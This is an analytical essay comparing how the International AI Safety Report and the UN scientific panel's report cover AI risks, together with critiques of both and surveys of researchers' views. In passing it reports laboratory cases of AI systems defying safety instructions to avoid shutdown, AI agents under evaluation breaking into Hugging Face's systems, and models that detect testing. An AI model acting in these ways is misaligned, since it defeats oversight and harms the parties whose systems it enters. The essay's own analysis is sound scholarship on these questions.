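| Unreliable systems | 5 | Observed errors such as invented facts and faulty code |
| Loss of control | 8 | Models that recognise when they are being tested; scenarios about later systems |
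| Labour markets | 5 | Employment data; disagreement among economists |
| Human autonomy | 7 | Early studies of critical thinking; figures on AI companion apps |

Loss of control gets the most space of any single risk, and labour markets get among the least. The differences are too small to suggest that the report is mainly about rogue AI. Deliberate misuse takes up half the pages. The sections on work and autonomy, which depend most directly on social science, take up 12 pages, a little under a quarter.

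The coverage of each risk differs more in the kind of evidence than in length. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the evidence is largely about what a model can do, which AI scientists can test. Whether an attack then succeeds depends on laboratories, police forces and hospital IT departments, and the authors concede that it is hard to assess how much material barriers still hinder someone who wants a biological weapon. On jobs, they report a dispute among economists without settling it. They acknowledge that evidence on some risks, particularly those from future capabilities, comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

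The 2026 edition covers a narrower range of social harms than the 2025 edition. It leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. According to a footnote, these fall outside its narrower focus on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The concentration of the AI market and the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't no longer have their own sections, while autonomy now has one.

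The UN's preliminary report covers a much wider range of topics in far fewer pages. Its findings by domain take up about 18 pages. Three of those pages cover human rights, information and democracy; two cover culture, personal flourishing and child safety; and three cover security and the environment. The economy gets roughly one page, which is very little given how many people want answers about it. The executive summary's main historical claim about employment is that over 60% of the jobs people held in 2018 did not exist in 1945.

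That summary again draws on different kinds of evidence. It includes a study finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months, laboratory cases of AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and severe mental health incidents, some fatal, linked to chatbots that flatter their users. It also cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

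### Dobbe's objection to the safety report

A week after the first full edition appeared, Dobbe (2025) argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the problem was more fundamental than missing topics. Roel Dobbe works at Delft University of Technology on system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with the risks of software-based systems for decades. The field's central idea, which Kroll and colleagues share, is that safety is a property of the whole system, including its people and rules.

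Dobbe rests much of his case on two entries in the 2025 glossary. One defines a system as AI models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters, but leaves out the people who use the system and the organisation that runs it. The other defines an AI system's safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", with examples that include use for nefarious purposes and costly malfunctions. Dobbe thinks these examples leave room for a broader view, since nefarious use involves a person, but that the definition still directs attention to the model's outputs. If people and organisations aren't part of the system, then training staff, changing a work procedure or banning a use don't count as changes to it, and an engineer trying to make the system safer may never consider them.

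He also cites the report's conclusion that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, which he thinks confuses safety with reliability. One of his examples is a facial recognition system that may identify people almost perfectly and still be dangerous, because a government can use it to persecute a minority. The other is weather forecasting for aircraft. Forecasts are often wrong, but flying stays safe because pilots receive new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. This implies that people can use an unreliable AI model safely in the right surroundings. But Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, because nobody can specify safe surroundings for a product meant for every purpose, and he recommends simpler, specialised systems wherever lives are at stake.

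Dobbe objects to another passage, which warns of serious risks from malfunctions "even when users have no intention to cause harm". He argues that once a type of malfunction is known, the developer can foresee it, and that focusing on users' intentions may shift responsibility onto people who have no way to spot the fault. He also complains that the authors list risks without explaining how they chose them.

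Some of this criticism was unfair even in 2025. By Dobbe's own account, the report discussed competitive pressure, the information that companies withhold from governments, and the need for system safety, which it defined to include organisational structures and human factors. He complained that the executive summary left out the need for system safety. He is also recommending his own discipline, as Kroll and colleagues did when they wrote about jurisdiction.

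The criticism applies less to the 2026 edition's treatment of remedies. Of the 50 pages on managing risk, 12 cover technical safeguards, eight cover technical and institutional challenges, and another eight cover ways to make society more resilient. The executive summary discusses developers' incentives to keep information to themselves and to put speed before caution. The choice of contributors may partly explain this. Shalaleh Rismani, one of four core writers, had written with Dobbe on analysing hazards in AI systems, and Dobbe is among the informal reviewers.

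But Dobbe's main point still applies. The new edition describes general-purpose AI systems as "software programmes that learn patterns from large amounts of data", which again leaves out the people around them. It also covers technical safeguards and social resilience in separate sections, although Dobbe had argued that accidents come from the interaction between the technical and the social. The narrower scope also draws attention away from how people use AI, because a report that selects risks by their closeness to the frontier of capability will tend to leave out harm from a mediocre system used carelessly, such as a wrongful arrest based on an old facial recognition program.

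### The UN panel and its critics

The best-known objection to the UN report appeared on the website Tech Policy Press a week after the report's release. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) write that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms and inequalities of existing systems in much less depth. They add that these emphases "mirror the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members". They do not name these members, but the obvious candidate is Bengio, co-president of LawZero, an organisation that researches safer forms of AI.

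Tucker and colleagues work at the AI Policy Lab in Umeå University's computing department, so this is another dispute that isn't between disciplines. They say they don't doubt the members' integrity, but they are concerned about the panel's methods. The panel published no account of how it selected and ranked its topics, so a reader can't tell whether a topic is prominent because it is important or because of who took part. They also object that the panel warns that companies often assess the safety of their own products, then relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from those companies and people close to them. They want the panel to publish its methods, its disagreements and each member's interests. The panel gets its funding from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but has not disclosed the amounts. Omidyar has also given money to Tech Policy Press, as the site's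 editors note, and Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

The criticism of the method is well founded. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that when the General Assembly appointed the members in February, one speaker urged them to agree on how they would write reports and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The preliminary report includes a disclaimer that members need not endorse every point, but little about what they disagreed on.

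The claim about emphasis is weaker. None of the report's 15 headings for its findings mentions catastrophe, extinction or loss of control. Three concern the concentration of AI development or unequal access to it, and others concern human rights, democracy and child safety. The executive summary's account of risk begins with child sexual abuse material and deepfakes and covers catastrophic outcomes later. Headings are a crude measure, since a single paragraph warning of catastrophe can dominate a document. But if they show members' influence at all, they show that of a journalist, Ressa, and a social scientist, Livingstone, as clearly as Bengio's. According to one heading, AI "can erode the shared reality", and Ressa is known for her campaigns on information integrity. Children's rights, Livingstone's subject, appear in one heading and child safety in another.

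On the day of the launch, Ressa told reporters that the panel had taken a cautious approach and included only findings with broad scientific consensus, as reported in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This doesn't answer the criticism, because it explains how the panel chose findings but not why it considered some topics and not others. A consensus rule could also work against social science. If economists are divided over jobs, the panel's 40 members have less to agree on, which may be one reason the economic section is so short.

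The panel has since published its first thematic brief, which gives the critics stronger evidence because the panel could have chosen any kind of risk and chose loss of control. It defines this as a situation where humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The brief, released on 21 September 2026 and announced in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), assesses an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control that researchers had long warned of had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it.

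The panel may have chosen this subject simply because it had promised briefs on fast-moving developments, and this was a real event that governments were asking about. The brief also covers more than its subject suggests. Its immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and it draws on incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine for remedies. Qinghua Lu, a panel member who works on AI engineering, called for assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it", which is close to what Dobbe wanted. The panel says that it does not predict a severe loss of control, but also that uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

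At an event in New York on the same day, panel members called for a calmer discussion of AI risk. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", and Ressa complained that people discuss AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much. Bengio wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate". These remarks count against the claim that the panel has a catastrophist agenda, although what members say to reporters doesn't show what they choose to write about. The next annual report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due in time for a second meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

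### Two research communities

Both reports summarise existing research, so a division in that research could appear in the reports no matter who wrote them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the division between AI safety, which deals with issues such as deceptive systems and existential risk, and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased decisions.

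The researchers began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that weren't really about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of matches, so scores ran from 0 for papers with only ethics keywords to 1 for papers with only safety keywords. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 were mixed. The researchers scored each author in the same way, based on that author's papers.

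Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within safety or within ethics. But 51% of these people had mixed scores, and Roytburg and Miller don't make clear how they counted ties to this group in the total. Of the ties involving a safety researcher, 73.5% went to another safety researcher, and the equivalent share for ethics was 68.2%.

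The other headline result, that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities, is much less impressive than the abstract makes it sound. The underlying table covers authors, not papers, and shows that 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety to ethics pass through the best-connected 5% of people. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of this concentration would therefore exist in the same network whatever subjects people worked on, because a few prolific authors connect everyone else. The share of safety-ethics researcher pairs linked by five steps or fewer is more informative. It is 16.9%, against 21.5% with shuffled labels, which indicates a real but moderate separation.

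These labels are based on research topics, not degrees. A sociologist who wrote about the loss of control over AI agents would count as a safety researcher, and a computer scientist who found racial bias in facial recognition would count as an ethics researcher. Nearly all the conferences are computing conferences, so many people on both sides probably trained in the same departments. This weakens the claim that computer scientists overlook present harms because of their training, since in this sample they and their co-authors wrote about ethics at least as often as about safety. The choice of conferences partly explains this balance, as two of the 12 specialise in ethics or fairness and only one in secure and trustworthy systems.

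Roytburg and Miller claim that international safety reports have largely neglected bias and fairness, and they cite the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. That edition covered bias, but the next one dropped it.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an earlier qualitative study by Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors, suggests why two groups with similar degrees might care about different risks. It argues that AI safety grew up around a community with shared moral convictions. The community drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously. Ahmed and co-authors examined online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argued that the community's beliefs and institutions reinforce one another. Members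 go on to take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations. This kind of study can describe how a belief spreads, but it can't show how common the belief is or whether it is wrong. If the account is right, people's friends and first employer may predict their view of AI risk better than their degree does, and counting disciplines will miss that pattern.

### Separating membership from other causes

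Critics of both bodies infer that computer scientists' interests shape the report, because computer scientists write it and it covers what interests them. The report does match their interests in places, but several other things could explain that.

One influence on which risks the reports cover is their mandate. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park singled out risks at the frontier of AI, and Bengio and colleagues cite it as grounds for their focus. They also say that they narrowed the 2026 edition partly to complement the UN panel, whose remit is wider. Another influence is money and staff. People from Britain's AI Security Institute make up most of the safety report's secretariat, and a government agency concerned with security might well steer attention towards cyberattacks without anybody intending it. Deadlines matter too, because the UN panel had to publish in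 time for Geneva, less than five months after its appointment. The reports also depend on existing research. If hardly anyone has studied how AI affects local courts, even a panel of judges would have little to summarise. A shortage of social scientists may still be to blame in such a case, but it would have had its effect years earlier, when universities and funders decided what to study.

The choice of topics can also determine who is recruited. A government that wants a report on biological weapons will recruit people who know about biological weapons. Deborah Raji, known for auditing biased facial recognition, and Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy use of language models, helped write the 2025 edition. Neither is on the contributor list for the 2026 edition, which no longer includes bias and environmental impacts as topics. Perhaps these topics were dropped because nobody was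 there to argue for them, but it is at least as likely that the organisers chose a narrower scope first and then had no chapters for Raji and Strubell to write.

AI scientists make up about the same share of the UN panel (73%) as of the safety report's senior advisers (71%), and Bengio helps to lead both bodies. Yet the UN panel's report covers democracy, culture and children's rights, while the safety report covers pathogens and cyberattacks. The mandates can explain that difference, but the members' disciplines can't. Similarly, the safety report's coverage of social harms shrank between the 2025 and 2026 editions, even though both had the same chair and had Acemoglu, Margetts and Nelson as senior advisers. Both comparisons are rough, because senior advisers have less power over a text than panel members do, and fewer than half of the 2025 writers returned for 2026.

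A government could properly test whether the mix of disciplines affects which risks a report covers by giving two teams the same mandate, budget, deadline and collection of studies. One team would be mainly computer scientists, and the other would have equal numbers of economists, political scientists and sociologists. If the two lists of risks were much the same, the mix of disciplines would matter little for coverage. The test would need several pairs of teams, because any two groups will differ somewhat. Giving different mandates to teams of the same make-up would show how much the mandate matters by itself.

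There is an easier way that uses only records the two bodies already hold. Reviewers of the International AI Safety Report comment on drafts, and the writers decide what to incorporate. Someone with access to the comments could check how often social scientists proposed a new risk or a different framing, and whether the writers accepted those proposals as often as similar, equally well-supported ones from computer scientists. That person could also compare the number of pages on each risk with the number of published studies on it. Tucker and colleagues have demanded that the UN panel publish its deliberations. If it did, outsiders could make these comparisons too.

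## What surveys of AI researchers and risk specialists show

Selected experts wrote the International AI Safety Report and sit on the UN panel. A survey can reach thousands of other researchers, so it can show whether the wider field has the same priorities. But the answers depend a good deal on the form of the question, so results can seem contradictory when the questions differ. Since 2022, survey teams have asked people who work on AI to name their greatest worry, estimate the probability of catastrophe, rate a list of risks and say who should have input on regulation.

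### What AI researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team in the science and technology studies department at University College London (UCL), who think it is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team collected 43,325 papers posted in four AI-related sections of an online preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of the papers’ authors, chosen at random. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. The share who finished was 5.3%, and the final dataset has 4,260 responses. About 77% of these respondents worked at universities or research organisations, 71% had doctorates and 81% were men. Not all were AI scientists in the strict sense, because the archive also carries papers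 by social scientists who study AI and by researchers in other sciences who use it.

The team asked one open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" After trying software and finding the results unhelpful, they sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The leading worries appear below, along with some others that matter to the dispute over AI risk.

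| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, meaning deliberate harm | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

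Existential risk comes sixteenth in the full list, named by about 126 people. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. Karanam, who was the main coder and spent a summer reading the answers, draws the same lesson in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* She found the answers much more varied and down-to-earth than the headlines about extinction.

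The ranking depends partly on how the coders divided the categories. They kept "alignment and control" separate from existential risk, though some people in the alignment category may fear extinction and others a badly supervised system in a hospital. If the coders had merged the two, the total could have reached 7.4%, about level with jobs. Adding the small categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment would bring it to at most 12%, more than any single category in the table. Merging would also raise the total for concerns about how people use AI, since nearly 25% of the answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use.

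Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She also noticed that few of the people who worried about misuse said who would misuse AI, or for what. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pathogen would probably have been counted under malicious use, so the table doesn't show how many respondents feared a catastrophe of any kind. But even on the most generous count, about seven in eight answers didn't mention losing control of advanced AI, so in mid-2024 this was not the main worry of most people who published AI research.

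The answers also count against the idea that AI scientists fail to notice social harms. Respondents had no list to choose from, and misinformation and jobs still came third and fourth. But they rarely mentioned some other social risks, with only 0.2% naming geopolitics and 0.1% naming the public's lack of involvement in decisions about AI.

Answers differed somewhat by gender and sector. Among women, 8% named bias, compared with 4% of men. If women had made up half the sample, bias would have risen from 4.5% to about 6%, ahead of hype. This gives some support to the view that a field's membership affects which risks its members recognise, although the difference here is in gender, not discipline. Almost nobody in industry named environmental harm, compared with 2% in universities and research organisations. Yet respondents in universities, firms and the public sector were about equally likely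 to agree that computer scientists are best placed to understand AI's risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues had expected AI researchers to differ markedly from the public, and on benefits they did. About 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a 2023 survey of the British public. But both groups picked the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, but the team checked the British researchers separately and found no substantial differences.

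### Naming a worry and giving a probability

AI Impacts, an organisation that O'Donovan and colleagues describe as focused on existential risk, has run several of the best-known surveys of AI researchers. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants and asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more.

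One survey suggests that about 3% of AI researchers are most worried about extinction, and another that two in five see a substantial chance of something comparable. Both can be true of the same people. Imagine ten researchers who each think that AI is certain to help fraudsters and has a 10% chance of ending humanity. Asked for their greatest worry, all ten might say fraud, because they see it every week or feel they can do something about it. A newspaper could use those answers to report that no AI researcher is most worried about extinction, or use the same ten people's probability estimates to report that the average AI researcher sees a one-in-ten chance of it.

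An open question measures what comes to mind first, and because respondents can give only one main answer, it doesn't measure how they regard the risks they left out. A probability question makes everyone consider the same outcome, including people who have never thought about it, and some of them may write down 5% or 10% because it sounds suitably cautious. The AI Impacts wording also covers permanent disempowerment, which the UCL coders put in a separate category.

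O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that its framing leaves no room for other ideas of risk. The objection is strong for social effects, since training in computer vision doesn't help a researcher estimate the chance that governments will lose control of events. But a minister deciding whether to prepare for a disaster needs some idea of how likely it is, and a list of worries doesn't provide one. The 3.4% figure doesn't imply that the other 96.6% consider extinction too unlikely to matter.

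The UCL team also interpret the answers as showing that researchers regard AI as "normal technology", a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and not as a potential superintelligence. This fits less well with their finding that about 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, while only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, though, so some respondents may have had something modest in mind. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%) and much less likely to worry about hype (2% versus 10%), so their expectations about capability seem to have shaped what they feared.

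Those expectations may have changed a great deal since the survey closed, two years before the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's figures on automated research. Such events could have made researchers more worried about control, and the spread of coding agents could have made them more worried about jobs. Field notes that the release of ChatGPT shifted researchers' expectations considerably, so the 3.4% reflects opinion in 2024 and may not hold now.

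### A panel of risk specialists

More recently, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a smaller group for much more detailed judgements in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. They recruited 272 people in 37 countries from academia, industry, government and civil society. Some received an invitation by email or through a colleague or professional network, and others volunteered through a public form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, safety organisation or policy think tank, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

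These requirements favour people who take AI risk seriously, because someone who considers it overblown is unlikely to have spent two years working on it. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more concerned than other experts.

The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw how the others had answered and why, and could change their ratings. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody introduced further measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic" measures that were worth their cost. The five risks with the highest average severity were as follows.

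| Risk | Average severity without new measures (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
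| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The order within this table means little, since only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom. Inequality and unemployment did not make the top five, but their estimated chance of catastrophe was still 11% even with pragmatic measures. Only four other risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and the centralisation of power. The estimate for the race between developers fell from 16.6% to 7%. One expert said inequality was "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems", and another pointed out that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. On this view, the distribution of wealth and power is much harder to change with pragmatic measures than a race, which people can slow by agreement. The survey described the measures only briefly, so the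 experts may have imagined quite different ones.

The two social risks overlap. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, defines the centralisation of power to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality. It defines the other category as inequality caused by job automation, worse employment or exploitative dependence on employers. An economist worried about the share of income going to the owners of AI companies could reasonably have had either in mind.

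"Catastrophe" also has a broad meaning here. It covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy and privacy. Because $100 billion is a fraction of 1% of annual world output, a wave of redundancies could qualify without any deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent. The finding that 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe is therefore not comparable with the extinction figures from AI Impacts. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as hundreds of millions of deaths have produced much lower estimates.

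The experts rated the severity of only those risks in which they claimed expertise. This avoids some epistemic trespassing, but it also means that different people rated different risks, in groups of between 34 and 163. If specialists tend to be more alarmed about their own subject, as the researchers think possible, every risk will be rated as more severe than the whole panel would have rated it, and comparisons between risks will partly reflect how alarmed each group is. The main text of the paper pools the ratings for each risk, without separating economists or sociologists from computer scientists, so we can't tell from the panel's concern about inequality whether its AI scientists shared it.

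In another question, all the experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the choices of 26.8%, the centralisation of power of 23.5%, and disinformation and influence of 22.1%. Loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities were each chosen by 21.6%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in this list but twentieth by severity. This gap resembles the one between the UCL and AI Impacts surveys, although here a single panel answered both questions. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have considered factors the severity scale missed, or that risks outside their expertise may have been more prominent in their minds.

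Risk specialists ranked power and inequality high, which shows at least that they take political and economic dangers seriously when presented with them. Among the UCL respondents, who had to think of a worry for themselves, fewer than 4% named the concentration of power. The specialists may have ranked these dangers high partly because they were given a ready-made list. That list came from a review of 74 earlier frameworks, and six of its 24 risks were socioeconomic or environmental.

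The experts saw one another's answers before giving their final ratings, so those ratings were not independent. The expert panel also overlaps with the bodies that write the official reports. Many of the study's co-authors sat on the expert panel, and the co-authors include Aleksandra Korolova, a member of the UN panel, and Stephen Casper, a writer of the International AI Safety Report.

The experts also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for addressing it. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. The researchers note that disagreement about vulnerability is largely factual, while disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. For example, better data could show whether the companies that supply computing power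 are exposed to some harm, but not how much blame they deserve. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the experts "point to" a need for stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination, which goes further than the survey. Some participants called for regulation in their comments, but the researchers never asked the panel which remedies would work.

### AI scientists as outsiders to AI safety

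Many AI scientists know little about the research on catastrophic risks from AI, even though a university would class it as part of their own discipline. Critics usually worry about AI scientists straying into economics or politics. Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, with a response rate of about 10%. He asked how well they knew various terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. For example, an AI system whose only aim is to run a factory would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't run the factory when it is off.

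Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Another 21% knew it fairly well or well, and the rest knew a little about it. The abstract gives the 21% as the share who had heard of the term, which makes respondents look less familiar with it than they were. A third of respondents were similarly unfamiliar with the alignment problem, and 58% with scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

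People who don't know a term may still understand the idea. Just over half of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Many were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from ordinary machine learning, including 41% who didn't know Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. The safety researchers in the sample knew slightly less than the others about some machine-learning topics. By Ballantyne's definition of a field, someone who designs image classifiers and goes on television to dismiss or predict an AI takeover may be trespassing, even within computer science.

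The survey also shows that apparent consensus can depend on how a statement is worded. Some 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered both questions about catastrophic risks, at least a fifth must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These views are compatible, just as someone may think that aviation engineers should be concerned about crashes and that nervous passengers exaggerate the danger.

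Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and it may arise because worried people seek out the literature. The small group of safety researchers, about ten people at most, may also account for part of the correlation. Most of them came through the Cambridge fellowship that also funded Field's work.

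Field's experiment gives little support to the idea that unfamiliarity is the main obstacle. Participants read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Field then asked about their beliefs again and found that no passage had a clear effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, especially with only 87 people left by then. Still, if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, we might expect a clear explanation from a leading AI researcher to change at least some opinions.

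### What AI scientists think of social science

Luye Bao, then at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, asked a question more central to the dispute: how AI scientists regard social science and other outside voices. In March and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, she surveyed corresponding authors of AI-related papers at American institutions. *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao 2022) reports responses from 2,352 people, about 8% of those she contacted. Around half worked in computer and information science. Roughly 12% were in the social sciences, which makes the survey unusually useful for comparing fields.

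Bao listed 13 groups and asked which should have a say if the United States drew up new rules for AI. University scientists came first with 91%, followed by regulatory agencies (79%), citizens (76%) and industry scientists (75%). Congress got 61%, large technology companies 47% and the White House 43%. Few respondents thought that only scientists should have a say. The list had no separate entry for social scientists. Bao had defined "scientists" to include them at the start of the questionnaire, but respondents who chose "university scientists" might well have been thinking of computer scientists.

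Bao then grouped respondents statistically by their pattern of answers. The largest group, at 30%, wanted nearly everyone on the list to have a say. Other groups prioritized industry (21%), government (17%), or experts and civic groups (15%). The remaining 17% had little enthusiasm for involving anyone, though 73% of them still included university scientists.

People who often read about AI's ethics and social implications were more likely to belong to the most inclusive group than to the industry, government or unenthusiastic groups. Citing such work was not significantly linked to membership in the most inclusive group, but in one comparison it only narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which makes the difference between reading and citing less clear. The questions covered any journal article, policy document or report on these topics, so an essay by a computer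 scientist could count. Bao concludes that her results confirm the value of bringing social science into AI research, but they fit at least as well with the explanation that people who already care about the public's role choose to read more about it.

A respondent's research field made no significant difference to which group they belonged to, so social scientists who published on AI did not differ reliably from computer scientists in their views on who should have a say. This is the surveys' most direct evidence against the assumption that discipline determines outlook, but it has two weaknesses. First, social scientists who write AI papers are hardly typical of social scientists. Second, Bao's analysis controlled for other factors, including how risky respondents thought AI was, how much they read about its social implications, and whether they considered it useful to divide the sciences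 into hard and soft. Social scientists in her sample read more on these topics and were less attached to that division. If training in social science affects people's views on regulation partly by changing their reading and attitudes, the analysis will have removed that part of the effect.

Field did make some difference elsewhere in the study, where life scientists saw lower risks and lower benefits in AI than computer scientists did. A 2025 article by Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, compared 2,352 AI scientists with the public. About 41% of the scientists and 21% of the public saw both high risks and high benefits, while 21% of the scientists and 4% of the public were simply positive. The dissertation had likewise found that scientists and the public saw similar levels of risk but that scientists expected greater benefits, and the UCL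 team found much the same two years later.

Bao also asked how likely respondents were to use insights from social science in their own AI work, from defining the research question to assessing its effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave themselves an average of 3.7 and most other AI scientists an average of 3.1. Respondents may have overrated themselves, and Bao thinks much of the gap comes from the minority who specialise in ethics and social impacts. The best predictor of people's own willingness was whether they thought social science was as rigorous as other sciences.

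Her survey included an experiment on whether a short appeal could raise that willingness. She assigned people at random to one of four conditions:

- A text in the style of the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, with the title "We should collaborate with social scientists", presented the appeal as coming from fellow AI researchers.
- A text in the style of *Nature Human Behaviour*, with the title "AI scientists should collaborate with us", presented much the same appeal as coming from outside.
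- A text in the style of *Nature Biotechnology* was about gene-edited crops and served as a comparison.
- A fourth group read nothing.

None of the texts significantly changed how likely people were to use social science themselves. The appeal from outside made them expect other AI scientists to be less likely to use it, but the effect was very small: 0.19 points compared with the text about crops and 0.15 compared with no text. About a third of the participants in each condition could not name the journal afterwards. Bao suggests that calls for collaboration should appear in journals that AI scientists value and avoid the language of "us" and "them". This is sensible advice, but she changed the journal and the wording together, so we can't tell from her experiment which mattered. She also measured what people said they would do, and whether they ever worked with a social scientist is more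 important.

### Agreement, field and accuracy

The surveys show limited consensus. Most AI researchers think that the technology's benefits at least match its risks, and most of Field's respondents thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophes. There is no similar agreement on which risk matters most. No worry in the UCL survey reached 11%, and barely a quarter of the Delphi panel picked the leading risk, even with three choices each. The evidence does not support claims that AI researchers as a body put extinction first or that they dismiss it.

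AI researchers also disagree about capabilities, which are much closer to their expertise. About half of the UCL respondents thought AGI was inevitable. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues also describe, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. These answers are compatible, since new methods might succeed where current ones fail. But forecasts about jobs or elections depend on assumptions about capabilities, and researchers don't agree on those assumptions.

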